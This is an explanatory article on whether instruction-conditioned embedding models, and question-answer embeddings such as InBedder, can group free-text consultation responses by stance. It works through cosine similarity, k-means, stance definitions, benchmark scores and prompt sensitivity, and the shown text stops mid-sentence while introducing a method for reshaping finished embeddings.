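# Instruction-conditioned text embeddings for grouping opinions by stance

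## Stance, wording and what an embedding measures

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a text so that a computer can compare texts by distance. Most embedding models take only the text as input. Instruction-conditioned models also take a short instruction in ordinary language, such as "represent this text's position on rent control", and the vector depends on both. If the instruction works, software could group thousands of free-text answers to a public question by the position each one takes.

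Public bodies regularly face that job. The Independent Water Commission's call for evidence for England and Wales, *Independent Commission for Water*, drew more than 50,000 responses. Some consultations bring in tens or hundreds of thousands, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's release *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Officials used Consult, an AI tool that the government built in-house, for the water responses. According to government figures relayed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, sorting the responses into themes took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The quality also looks respectable. The official announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*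 reports F1 scores (a measure of agreement, with a maximum of 1) of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

Responses that share a theme can take opposing positions on it. DSIT's *Consult*, the government's description of the tool, lists "freedom of choice" as a possible topic for a consultation on advertising unhealthy food. That topic could include both people who think an advertising ban would undermine freedom of choice and people who think the advertisers already do. A related problem arose when the Canadian government used language models to summarise more than 11,000 submissions on AI strategy. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* objected that readers could not tell who, or how many, held the beliefs in the summary. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the government's summary of 32 expert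 papers with the papers and found that it had softened their advice so much that the disagreements nearly disappeared.

### From texts to groups

A typical embedding has hundreds of numbers or more, and no single one of them has an agreed meaning. The information lies in where a text sits relative to other texts. The usual closeness score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

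cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products; the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0. The score needed to count two texts as a match depends on the task. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which concerns the analysis of public comments by language models, merged groups of labels whose average similarity was 0.6 or more, so that "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" would count as one concept. Sensitivity to wording is an advantage for that purpose.

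Models learn where to put texts largely through contrastive training. The trainer supplies an anchor text, a positive that should end up near it and a negative that should end up further away. A loss function measures how badly the current vectors do, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, use this version, with a for the anchor, p for the positive and n for the negative:

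loss = log(1 + e^−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)))

When the positive and the negative are equally close to the anchor, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls below that as the positive moves closer to the anchor than the negative is.

The texts a model learns to place close together therefore depend on which pairs count as positives. Developers train and test generic models mainly on search, textual similarity and natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Blair and colleagues observe that such tasks tend to reward closeness between texts that discuss the same topic or answer the same query. Some training methods do push contradictions apart. SimCSE (2021), for example, uses a sentence that follows from the anchor as the positive and a sentence that contradicts the anchor as the negative. But the contradicting sentence need not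 share more words with the anchor than the positive does, so a model can often rank the two correctly without learning much about who agrees with whom.

Grouping is a separate step, and k-means is the standard method. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until no vector changes group. This process reduces the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared distances between each text's vector and the centre of its group.

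K-means can miss the best grouping because its result depends on the starting centres, so analysts run it many times. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) sorted members of citizens' assemblies into five clusters, using 30 random starts and keeping the run with the lowest sum of squared distances to the cluster centres. Its inputs were numerical ratings of considerations, so two people who were far apart had rated the considerations differently. With text embeddings, however, distance may not reflect a difference in opinion, and k-means follows the largest differences whether or not they are the ones the analyst cares about.

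### What counts as a stance

Stance is the position, such as support, opposition or neutrality, that a text expresses on a stated question. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) defines stance detection as determining whether a text's author favours, opposes or is neutral towards a target that the analyst has chosen beforehand. The stance therefore depends on the target as well as the text. A tweet insisting that pregnant women have rights is "in favour" if the target is the legalisation of abortion and "against" if the target is the pro-life movement.

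A text can express a stance towards something other than its topic. One tweet in their collection calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up. Its topic is Bush, but a reader can infer opposition to Donald Trump. Such indirect wording is common, and about 67% of the tweets with a recognisable stance on legalising abortion did not contain "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Not mentioning a target also does not make a tweet neutral towards it. Annotators found positive evidence of a neutral stance in fewer than 1% of cases, and the researchers put these in a "neither" category with tweets that gave no clue.

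Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language, could plausibly stand in for stance. To test this, Mohammad and colleagues had people label 4,163 tweets about five targets, first for stance and some months later for sentiment. For stance, at least eight annotators saw each tweet together with its target, and the researchers kept a tweet only if 60% of them agreed. For sentiment, annotators saw the tweet alone and judged its language. The researchers then considered a hypothetical system that is given the correct sentiment of every tweet and predicts stance from it, using whichever rule works best for each target.

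This system reached an F-score of 57.2 out of 100 on stance. Adding information on whether the tweet's opinion concerned the target or something else raised the score to 59.6. A simple classifier trained on stance labels, using short sequences of words and characters, scored 69.0. Guessing the most common stance for each target scored 65.2, although the uneven class sizes inflate that figure. When each of the five targets is scored separately and the results are averaged, guessing scores 40.1 and perfect sentiment labels score 53.1, so tone does carry some information about stance. On abortion it carried almost none, with perfect sentiment labels scoring 41.3 and guessing 40.3.

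People can also share a stance for incompatible reasons. Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions*, give two opinions in favour of Brexit. One supporter concedes that Brexit will bring economic loss but thinks a drastic fall in immigration makes it worthwhile. The other predicts prosperity, and more and better immigrants. Researchers counting positions should group these opinions together, but those mapping arguments should keep them far apart.

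Embeddings may be better for mapping arguments than for counting stances. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, used a language model to assign each post a stance and explain it, then embedded and clustered the explanations to find the reasons behind each stance. For opposition to data centres, all ten runs gave four stable clusters. This is not evidence that embeddings can separate the two sides, because the language model had already assigned the stances and the clustering used its tidy explanations instead of the posts.

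Willingness to endorse a statement is also distinct from stance. The two Brexit supporters would both vote Leave, but each would probably refuse to sign the other's statement. Blair and colleagues want an embedding that places a participant closer to a text the more they agree with it, which they call preferential similarity. Endorsement may also depend on how well a statement is put. Blair and colleagues tentatively suggest that their models partly learn the quality of a statement from votes, separately from the side it takes. The difference between endorsement and stance matters because much of the best evidence on opinion embeddings comes from people voting on one another's statements. Such votes are good evidence of stance on a simple for-or-against question, but weaker evidence when people on one side disagree about their reasons.

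### When the reversed opinion sits closer

A text's surface form is its words, spelling, grammar, length and tone. Problems arise when similarity in surface form doesn't match similarity in stance. Gurukar and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton looked presidential in a debate while Trump came across as manipulative, and a second sentence with the two names swapped. The sentences have the same words and overall sentiment but express opposed opinions. The older text-similarity measures that the researchers tried on real opinions often produced clusters with very little resemblance to the true ones, even when there were only two groups.

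Newer models take word order into account, which those older measures largely ignored, but they still have the same problem. Blair and colleagues give an example that has the form of a hard triplet, which consists of an opinion (the anchor), a text that agrees with it in different words, and a text that disagrees in similar words. The anchor says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics if people want to be free. The disagreeing text is identical except that "legal" becomes "illegal" and "no place" becomes "a place". The agreeing text reads, "To ensure true freedom, it's crucial that legislation remains secular, without religious influence."

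The generic model sentence-T5-XL gives the anchor a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the reversed statement and 0.82 with the paraphrased agreement, so grouping by similarity would pair the anchor with the statement that opposes it. This example alone is weak evidence, since the gap is only 0.05 and the paraphrase omits the explicit call for legality. But on 875 triplets of this kind, each of four generic models ranked the agreeing text closer to the anchor less than half the time.

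Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the vector into a part that carries stance and values and a part that carries everything else, which they call nuisance. The difference between the two cosine scores then splits in the same way:

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = stance margin + nuisance margin

In the example, the left side is −0.05. If the stance margin is positive, as it should be, the nuisance margin must be negative and larger in magnitude. Cosine similarity does not discount the nuisance margin, because it weights every direction in the space equally.

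The same split explains why generic embeddings can look better than they are. Blair and colleagues tried four models on data from Polis and Remesh, online platforms where participants vote on one another's statements. With all four, people approved of the statements closest to their own text more often than the most distant ones, by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. This signal is real and useful for some purposes. But people who share a stance often share vocabulary, so a model that responds mainly to vocabulary will appear to detect agreement to some extent.

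Practitioners have run into the problem without looking for it. *ArguAgent* (Kleiman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom tool that puts students with different views into the same discussion group. Its developers started with embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, found that "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" had highly similar embeddings, and moved the task to a language model. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes an attempt to draft survey statements on health-care policy, in which the clusters formed around keywords and names instead of arguments. Both papers report their abandoned attempts briefly and without scores, so they show that the failure happens in ordinary work but not how often.

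A model's benchmark rank only partly predicts how closely it will group texts the way people do. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compared people's groupings of texts with those of embedding models. It ranked the models by how well they matched people, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with their ranking on the Danish part of a general benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rankings put the models in the same order.

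### Four texts, two possible splits

A small model shows what an instruction would have to change. Suppose four people answer the same question, two for and two against, and on each side one person writes in one variety of the language and the other in a second. The variety could be a dialect, which is the language of a region or social group, or a register, which is the language used in a situation, such as a legal submission or a social media post. The model places the four texts on a plane at (s, v), (s, −v), (−s, v) and (−s, −v), where the horizontal distance s is the spread due to stance and the vertical distance v is the spread due to variety.

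With two clusters, k-means looks for the split with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares. Splitting by stance puts the centres at (s, 0) and (−s, 0), with every text a distance v from its centre, so the sum is 4v². Splitting by variety puts the centres at (0, v) and (0, −v), and the sum is 4s². Pairing opposite corners gives 4(s² + v²), and putting three texts against one gives 8(s² + v²)/3, both of which are always larger than the smaller of 4v² and 4s². The best split therefore follows stance only if s exceeds v.

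With s = 1 and v = 2, for instance, the within-cluster sum of squares is 16 for the stance split and 4 for the variety split, so k-means with a good start minimises this sum by grouping people by how they write. Even when s exceeds v, a run that starts at the centres of the variety split will stay there, which is why the restarts matter.

The triplet from Blair and colleagues fits this picture with a little idealisation. Suppose the paraphrase differs from the anchor only in wording and the reversed statement differs only in stance. Let the texts lie at ±v on a wording axis and ±s on a perpendicular stance axis. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so (2v)² = 0.36 and (2s)² = 0.26, which gives v = 0.30 and s ≈ 0.255. A fourth text, opposed to the anchor and worded differently, would complete the rectangle. K-means with two clusters would split the four texts by wording,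 because that gives a within-cluster sum of squares of 0.26, against 0.36 for a split by stance. The rest of the vector, about 85% of its squared length, is common to all four texts. This shared part explains why both similarities are so high, but it does not affect the split.

An instruction therefore helps if it raises s relative to v, but scaling both by the same factor has no effect. In the triplet, the ratio of s to v would need a seemingly small increase of about 18% before the stance split became the better one. Real collections are less tidy, and two complications matter.

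One factor is unequal group sizes. If stance and variety are independent, with a fraction q of the texts on one side and a fraction p in one variety, the texts will be grouped by stance rather than variety only when s²q(1 − q) is larger than v²p(1 − p). When the two varieties are equally common but only a tenth of respondents are opposed, s has to exceed v by two thirds. A grouping is therefore most likely to miss minority positions, which are often the ones a consultation most needs to find.

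The other complication is that stance can correlate with language variety. If the two sides nearly always write in different varieties, grouping texts by variety will score well as a grouping by stance, but it will misplace people who write like the other side. A convincing test therefore needs texts expressing both stances in each variety.

Researchers disagree about how to get s above v, and about whether to try. Some think an instruction is enough, because a capable embedding model already represents stance and a sentence naming the question makes it more prominent in the embedding. Others think the model must be trained on stance, using examples that match a text with a differently worded one that agrees and a similarly worded one that disagrees. A third group would judge stance outside the embedding, using either a language model that reads each answer or the participants' own votes.

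## The case for instructions: embedding models that read a task prompt

An instruction would be the most convenient way for an analyst with thousands of answers on rent control and no labelled examples to group them by stance. It takes almost no effort to write and requires no labelling or retraining. But it can only work if the model already represents each answer's stance and the standard vector gives that stance too little weight.

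Some of the best evidence for that premise comes from news articles. In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) embedded 2,144 New York Times articles with generic models and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the finished vectors. The probe identified the country where the news happened with 94 to 96% accuracy. When the researchers adjusted how much each word contributed to the vector, the match between clusters and countries rose by 15 to 27 points out of 100, while the probe's accuracy changed by at most one point. The original vectors therefore already contained the country, even though the distances between them didn't reflect it.

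Models trained on instructions can produce a similar change from a prompt alone. The same researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on customer messages. Each test measured whether the model placed a message closer to one that shared its emotion or to one that shared its intent (what the customer needed). Scores run from 100, if the requested criterion has no effect on the model's choices, to 200, if the choices always match it. Qwen3-Embedding scored 100 without an instruction and 190 with one. On the news articles, its combined score for grouping by topic and by country rose from 55.9 to 68.4 out of 100.

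None of these aspects is stance, although emotion is fairly close. Most of the articles named the country or its people, whereas people often only imply a position, as in the tweets on abortion that never used the obvious words. The case for using instructions to group opinions by stance is therefore an argument by analogy, and it depends on whether a model can generalise from the instructions in its training to a question that was not in its training.

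### How an instruction changes the vector

Software first joins the instruction and the text into one input and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token by a state, a vector that it updates layer by layer. In the attention step of each layer, the update for token i is a weighted sum over the tokens that it can attend to:

update_i = Σ_j α_ij c_j

Here c_j is a vector computed from token j's state, and the weights α_ij, which add up to 1, depend on the states of tokens i and j. The sum includes the instruction's tokens, so after a few layers the state of the word "landlords" can depend on whether the instruction specifies the topic or the position. A final step, pooling, turns the token states into a single vector.

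This mechanism lets an instruction affect the vector, but the model needs training for that effect to be useful. A model trained without instructions processes a question in the input like any other text. Luo and Chatziafratis found that such models followed the question in about half of the cases, which is no better than ignoring it.

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *One Embedder, Any Task*, introduced that training for general-purpose embeddings with the INSTRUCTOR model. They started from GTR, a family of embedding models trained for search, and trained it further on 330 datasets, each with a written instruction. Each instruction starts with "Represent the", followed by the domain, the type of text and the purpose. To produce a vector, INSTRUCTOR averages the final states of the text's tokens and leaves out those of the instruction, so the instruction can influence the vector only through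 attention.

For an input x, a matching text y⁺ and a set B that contains the match and several negatives, training raises the quantity

p = e^(s(x, y⁺)/γ) / Σ_(y in B) e^(s(x, y)/γ)

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, each made with its own instruction, and γ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula responds to differences in similarity. With a single negative and γ = 1, −log p equals the contrastive loss that Blair and colleagues use.

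The way Su and colleagues chose the pairs is encouraging for stance. Most of the datasets came with instructions but no pairs, so they built the pairs themselves. For classification tasks, they used an older embedding model to find similar texts. Two similar texts became a positive pair if they had the same label and a negative pair if they did not, so a negative pair was much like two opposed opinions in similar words. Two film reviews could be a positive pair under an instruction about genre and a negative pair under one about sentiment, and a model can get both right only by using the instruction.

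An ablation, which removes one component at a time, supports this explanation. Su and colleagues divided the training data into symmetric tasks, which compare texts of the same kind, and asymmetric tasks, such as matching questions to documents. Training on both kinds together hurt performance without instructions but improved it with them.

Across 70 evaluation datasets, 66 of them unseen in training, the 335-million-parameter INSTRUCTOR averaged 58.4, compared with 55.1 for the GTR model of the same size. Its clustering score rose from 41.6 to 45.3 and its classification score from 67.1 to 73.9. The prompt accounts for only part of these gains, because INSTRUCTOR was also trained on more data. A comparison of four levels of prompt detail is a better guide to the prompt's effect. Average performance improved at each step from no instruction to the dataset's name, then a word or two on the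 domain, then a full instruction.

The example closest to stance is a plot of two pairs of sentences. Adding an instruction about sentiment moved the pair with the same sentiment closer together and the pair with different sentiments further apart. An analyst would want the same effect for stance, but two pairs are only an illustration.

### From encoders to language models

Many later embedding models start from a large language model. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. The models use causal attention, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The developers add an end marker to the input and use its final state as the embedding, because only the last token can attend to the whole input.

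The order of the instruction and the text matters in such a model. Qwen3-Embedding puts the instruction first, so every token of the text can attend to it. Luo and Chatziafratis explain that if the text came first, its token states would be identical under every instruction. The instruction could then change only what later tokens, including the end marker, drew from those states.

The training set was also much larger than INSTRUCTOR's. A Qwen3 language model generated about 150 million text pairs for the first stage, covering retrieval, translation matching, classification and textual similarity. The second stage used about 7 million labelled pairs and 12 million selected synthetic ones. The developers then merged several saved versions of the model.

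Two details of this recipe could make it harder to group opinions by stance. For the second stage, the developers kept synthetic pairs only if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, which would tend to discard pairs that agree in very different words. The loss also excludes some negatives that score more than 0.1 above the positive, because they are assumed to be matches. This could exclude an opposing opinion in almost the same words, although the reversed statement on religion and politics, with a lead of 0.05, would not be excluded. Both effects are conjectures, since the paper's ablations cover the synthetic data and the merging but not these filters.

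### One-sided and two-sided instructions

Search engines usually need an instruction only on the query. Zhang and colleagues add one there and leave the documents plain. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Prompt Should Do More* that this lets one stored set of document embeddings serve many retrieval tasks. INSTRUCTOR adds an instruction to both texts being compared. The two instructions differ when the task matches questions to documents and are the same when it compares texts of one kind.

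Clustering has no separate query, so the solution is to treat every response as a query and give them all the same instruction. Embedding the responses as plain documents leaves out the instruction and produces a generic clustering. Luo and Chatziafratis treated the news articles as queries, embedding each one once with a question about topic and once with a question about location. However, every new question requires a new set of embeddings. Ten questions about 50,000 responses would take 500,000 embeddings, compared with 50,000 for a generic model.

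Even a two-sided instruction may do nothing useful. Suppose it adds the same vector d to every text. For any two texts a and b,

(a + d) − (b + d) = a − b

so every distance stays the same, and so does the k-means grouping. If only half the texts had the instruction, d would become an extra difference between the halves, and a large d would make k-means separate the prompted texts from the rest. The instruction helps only if it moves different texts differently.

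On a dataset where every pair of sentences has its own instruction, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's similarity scores had a correlation of −0.017 with the correct ones, which is effectively zero. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that training is partly responsible. Because one instruction serves a whole task in training, the model may learn to shift all of that task's embeddings together, which doesn't help grouping, instead of picking out the words that matter. This may be less of a problem for a consultation, where one instruction also serves the whole collection. The improved grouping of news articles also can't come from a common shift alone, so the model must do at least some of what stance grouping requires.

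### Choosing a model and writing the prompt

An analyst who wants to name rent control in the prompt needs a model that accepts free wording. Some developers offer only a few set prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) recommends limiting prompts in this way as one means of making scores depend less on phrasing, and cites Jina's v5 embedding models as an example. The restriction is a drawback for grouping opinions by stance, because the analyst can't state the question in the prompt.

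The table lists some of the models available in 2026. It omits checkpoints trained specifically on stance, and InBedder, which embeds the answer to a question.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Instructions | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSTRUCTOR | 0.1B, 0.3B, 1.5B | Open | Free wording, on every text | Su and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Open (Apache 2.0) | Free wording, by default on queries only | Zhang and colleagues |
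| GritLM-7B | 7B | Open | Trained with instructions | Luo and Chatziafratis; size from Zhang and colleagues |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.6B | Open | Free wording in a set template | *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* |
| KaLM-embedding-multilingual-mini-instruct-v2.5 | At most 0.6B | Open | A different prompt for each task | Kostiuk and Enevoldsen |
| EmbeddingGemma-Scandi | 0.3B | Open | A task name in a set template | *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* |
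| BGE v1.5 (English) | At most 0.6B | Open | One standard search prompt | Kostiuk and Enevoldsen |
| Sentence-T5-XXL | 4.8B | Open | None | Su and colleagues |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Not public | Closed | Used without a prompt | *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* |

Prompt templates differ between models, and the analyst should copy the one for the model in use. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the input is "Instruct:" and the instruction, then "Query:" and the text on a new line. A stance version might read "Instruct: Identify the position this response takes on rent control", then "Query: Rent caps drive small landlords out of the market." INSTRUCTOR's prompt for film reviews is "Represent the Review sentence for classifying emotion as positive or negative:". A similar stance prompt could be "Represent the consultation response for classifying its position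 on rent control as for or against:".

### What leaderboards can and can't tell an analyst

The obvious way to choose among these models is by their scores on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which averages results over many tasks and has a public leaderboard. In figures Zhang and colleagues collected in June 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 70.6 on the multilingual version, multilingual-e5-large-instruct 63.2 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 58.9. The models ranked in the same order on clustering alone.

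But a high clustering score may mostly reflect grouping by topic. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen list the default prompts for two of the benchmark's clustering tasks. One is "Identify the topic or theme of StackExchange posts based on the titles", and the other is an instruction to identify the main category of medical papers. A model can do well on both by grouping texts by topic, which an analyst of stance is trying to avoid.

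The average is also a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions. In the benchmark's category for retrieval with instructions, the 4B version of Qwen3-Embedding scored 11.6 and the 8B version 10.1, although the 8B version had the higher average. Similarly, GritLM-7B scored 3.5 and multilingual-e5-large-instruct −0.4, although the latter had the higher average.

Myntti and colleagues show that a model can do well while making little use of its prompt. They tested eight models, including recent ones such as Octen-Embedding-8B and Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1-0.6b, with about 50 instructions each. Some instructions had nothing to do with the task, and one was a string of random keystrokes. For retrieving answers to science questions, relevant instructions made up between 14% and 57% of the top places, depending on the model, compared with 100% if they had all ranked above the irrelevant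 ones. The random keystrokes were among the best prompts for Octen-Embedding-8B. Relevant instructions still scored higher overall for seven of the eight models, so the wording has some effect.

The researchers attribute this partly to how the tests are designed. A benchmark's pool of candidates rarely contains a text that resembles the query but doesn't fit the instruction, so a model can find the right answer by general similarity. When the researchers added paraphrases of the queries to the pool, models could fail to follow even simple instructions. An opposed opinion in similar words poses the same problem, and a benchmark without such texts can't show which models handle it.

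### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Leaderboard scores usually come from one prompt per task. To find out how much the choice of prompt affects scores, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open models of up to 0.6 billion parameters on 11 English datasets. They used language models to write the prompts and removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 prompts per dataset, averaging about eight words each. They measured sensitivity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.

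The median standard deviation was moderate, at 2 to 6% of a model's average score, or 1.2 to 3.6 points for a model that averages 60. For the BGE models, the standard deviation reached 30 to 45% of the average on some tasks. This is less surprising because they use the same search prompt for every task by default, so they are a poor guide to models that take free-form instructions.

Still, the gap between the best and worst prompts is large even for models that do. When classifying tweets by sentiment, multilingual-e5-large-instruct scored 0.645 with "eng sentiment analysis - classify:" and 0.485 with "Determine the class for the given passage:". Only the first prompt mentions sentiment, which is consistent with the idea that an instruction can make an embedding emphasize a chosen aspect of the text. When clustering StackExchange titles, the KaLM model scored 0.777 with "Cluster these StackExchange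 titles:" and 0.556 with "Group similar texts:".

But a more detailed prompt doesn't always help. On Touché, a dataset that tests retrieval of arguments on controversial questions, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 0.699 with the default prompt, "Retrieve text based on user query", and 0.383 with one that named the dataset and described the task as argument retrieval. This result contrasts with the steady gains from detail that Su and colleagues found. An analyst probably can't tell from reading two stance prompts which will work better.

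Trying several prompts takes little effort, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen say that a developer who tests even a small set of task-specific prompts can gain up to 10 percentage points. But the analyst needs labelled responses to find out which prompt works best, and much of the appeal of instructions was that they needed no labels. The best of 40 prompts on a small sample will also look better than it is, so the analyst should check it on responses that weren't used to choose it.

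Prompt choice can also change which model looks best. Any of the six models could come first if it had its best prompts and the others had their worst. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper bound, and ranks changed much less when the other models kept their default prompts.

### Testing models against people's groupings

Instead of relying on a leaderboard, researchers can compare models' judgments with those of the people who will use the results. In the Danish part of *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, six experts arranged statements about policy problems on a canvas, 20 at a time, placing similar ones close together. For sets of three statements, the researchers then checked whether each model agreed with the experts about which of two was closer to the third.

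The best of the 32 models was paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet, a fairly simple model that the researchers ran without a prompt. It ranked only 14th on the Danish part of the benchmark. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct came second. Even the best models fell 18 to 27 points short of the experts' agreement with one another.

How well a model's clusters matched the experts' clusters also correlated more strongly with its rank in the exercise (0.86) than with its benchmark rank (0.56). The comparison somewhat favours the exercise, because the experts' clusters came from the same arrangements.

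The study is a weaker test of instructions because only two models had a prompt in the main runs. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B had none, so its poor clustering of the Danish statements doesn't show how well it could do with one. In a separate check, the researchers tried ten prompt conditions per model, half of which named the policy domain. The largest gain was 0.08, on a scale where the best model scored 0.39 and perfect agreement is 1. Naming the domain helped in some cases and hurt in others.

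The experts could arrange the statements however they liked, and they tended to group those that diagnosed the same underlying problem rather than those that took the same stance. An analyst could adapt the method to stance by asking people to arrange a sample of responses by position, then using those arrangements to compare both models and prompts.

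## The case for embedding the answer to a question

An analyst can also phrase the instruction as a question, such as "Does the writer support the ban?", and embed the answer instead of the text. Texts that imply the same answer should then have similar embeddings, even if they are worded very differently. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Answer is All You Need* with a model called InBedder. They argue that INSTRUCTOR may not follow new instructions because people wrote only a limited range of instructions for its training. Language models can already answer all sorts of questions about a text. The question determines whether two texts match. For example, "I love cats" and "I love dogs" lead to the same answer to "Do they love animals?" but different answers to "What animals do they love?"

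### From an answer to a vector

The most literal version of the idea is to have a language model write an answer and then embed that answer with an ordinary embedding model. Since there may be several valid answers, Peng and colleagues sample a few and average their vectors, which they call re-encoding. For a text x and a question q, the average approximates

E(x, q) = Σ_Y P(Y | x, q) e(Y)

where P(Y | x, q) is the probability that the language model gives the answer Y, and e(Y) is the embedding of that answer. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the model answers "yes" to two texts with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The distance between the two vectors is then

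|p₁ − p₂| · |e(yes) − e(no)|

The wording of a text can now affect its position only by changing the model's answer. In the earlier example with four texts, v would be zero if the model answered correctly in both varieties of the language. But the embedding would also lose the reasons people give. Every text would lie on a line between "yes" and "no", and the analyst might as well use the model's answers directly.

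InBedder is less extreme, and its main versions use the state of the prompt's last token as the embedding. A language model predicts each token from the state of the token before it, so this state, which predicts the first word of the answer, should already contain much of the answer. Computing it takes one pass through the model, without generating any text.

Peng and colleagues compared this state with the last state of the answer and with the average state over the prompt, the answer, or both. In an ordinary Llama 2 chat model, averaging over the answer worked better than averaging over the prompt, and re-encoding worked better still. After InBedder's training, the state that predicts the first word did best by a clear margin.

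Training the model to give short answers makes this possible. Chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Based on the input provided", whose first word has nothing to do with the answer. The researchers therefore trained existing language models on about 200,000 combinations of a paragraph, a question and an answer. These came from 11 question-answering datasets, mostly ones whose answers can't simply be copied from the paragraph. Removing stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") left answers of about three words on average. The model only had to predict the answer, so the training used no positive or negative pairs.

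A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might receive the responses "A ban would take away people's freedom to choose" and "These adverts take away people's freedom to choose". A generic model would probably place them close together. InBedder's input is the response, followed by the question "Does the writer support the ban?" and a marker where the answer begins. For the first response, the model's state at the marker should favour a word such as "no" or "opposes". For the second, it should favour "yes" or "supports", although the model has to infer this because the response never mentions a ban. A third response, "Kids can't get through a cartoon without a burger ad", should land near the second despite sharing almost no words with it. If the analyst instead asks "What value does the writer appeal to?", the first two responses should move back together, because both appeal to freedom.

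The method should work this way, but a state holds more than the answer. Two responses can produce quite different states that lead to the same first word, so the vector may still reflect some of the differences in their wording.

### Testing whether the question matters

Peng and colleagues built three tests in which the correct result depends on the question. None involves stance, but the first is structured like the hard triplets described earlier. GPT-4 wrote an optimistic and a frustrated version of each customer message to a bank, keeping the intent the same, and then wrote versions with the same emotions but a different intent. In an emotion triplet, the anchor could be a frustrated message about exchange rates, the positive a frustrated message about a lost card, and the negative an optimistic message about exchange rates. A model that compares messages by subject matter would wrongly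 place the anchor closer to the negative.

Half of the 12,320 triplets are about emotion, and the other half contain the same messages with the positive and the negative swapped, so that intent is the criterion. A model that ignores the question and gets a fraction p of the emotion triplets right will therefore get 1 − p of the intent triplets right. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions:

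2p(1 − p) / (p + (1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p)

This can't exceed 0.5, or 50 on the researchers' 100-point scale. The generic model e5-large-v2 scored 30, which corresponds to satisfying one criterion 81% of the time and the other 19%. INSTRUCTOR scored 48, which a model could match while ignoring the instruction. InBedder scored 90 with 7 billion parameters and 91 with 355 million.

In the second test, GPT-4 wrote two questions for each pair of similar sentences, one that separates the sentences and one that does not. The similarity scores should be low for the first question and high for the second. InBedder's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the correct labels, which is weak but clearly better than −0.15 for INSTRUCTOR and 0 for a model without instructions. This test is probably a better guide than the triplets to how the model handles unfamiliar questions, because almost every pair has its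 own question, whereas emotion and intent recur throughout the triplets.

The third test groups the collection of New York Times articles once by topic and once by country. It is scored by V-measure, which is 0 when the clusters contain no information about the labels and 100 when they match the labels exactly. InBedder's combined score was 65, compared with 50 for both INSTRUCTOR and e5-large-v2. InBedder averaged 58.8 across the three tests, but only 52.5 when the researchers left stopwords in the answers they trained it on. Re-encoding the answers of an ordinary Llama 2 chat model of the same size averaged 41.8.

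InBedder also seems to depend on the content of its prompt more than some other models. For several clustering tasks, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten correct questions, ten that hinted at the task and ten incorrect ones about something else. The gap in clustering performance between correct and incorrect questions was larger for InBedder than for INSTRUCTOR. This is reassuring because random keystrokes were among the best prompts for one of the models that Myntti and colleagues tested.

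Some clusters focused on a single aspect more than others. When the researchers grouped 2,296 student reviews of professors by the aspect discussed, 85% of one cluster was about the professor's personal qualities, but the most common aspect in the largest cluster accounted for only 41% of its reviews. The model can also write out its short answers, which is useful because the words that are unusually common in a cluster's answers can serve as its label.

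### Reshaping finished embeddings

Like other instruction-conditioned models, InBedder has to process every text again for each new question. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, timed this on 127,600 short news articles. The 7-billion-parameter version took about four and a half hours per question on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 50,000 texts of similar length would take about an hour and three quarters. The researchers attribute the long running time to generating answers, which the one-pass version of InBedder doesn't do, so some of this time may be unnecessary.

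Their alternative, GSTransform, embeds the collection once with a generic model and then reshapes the finished vectors for each question:

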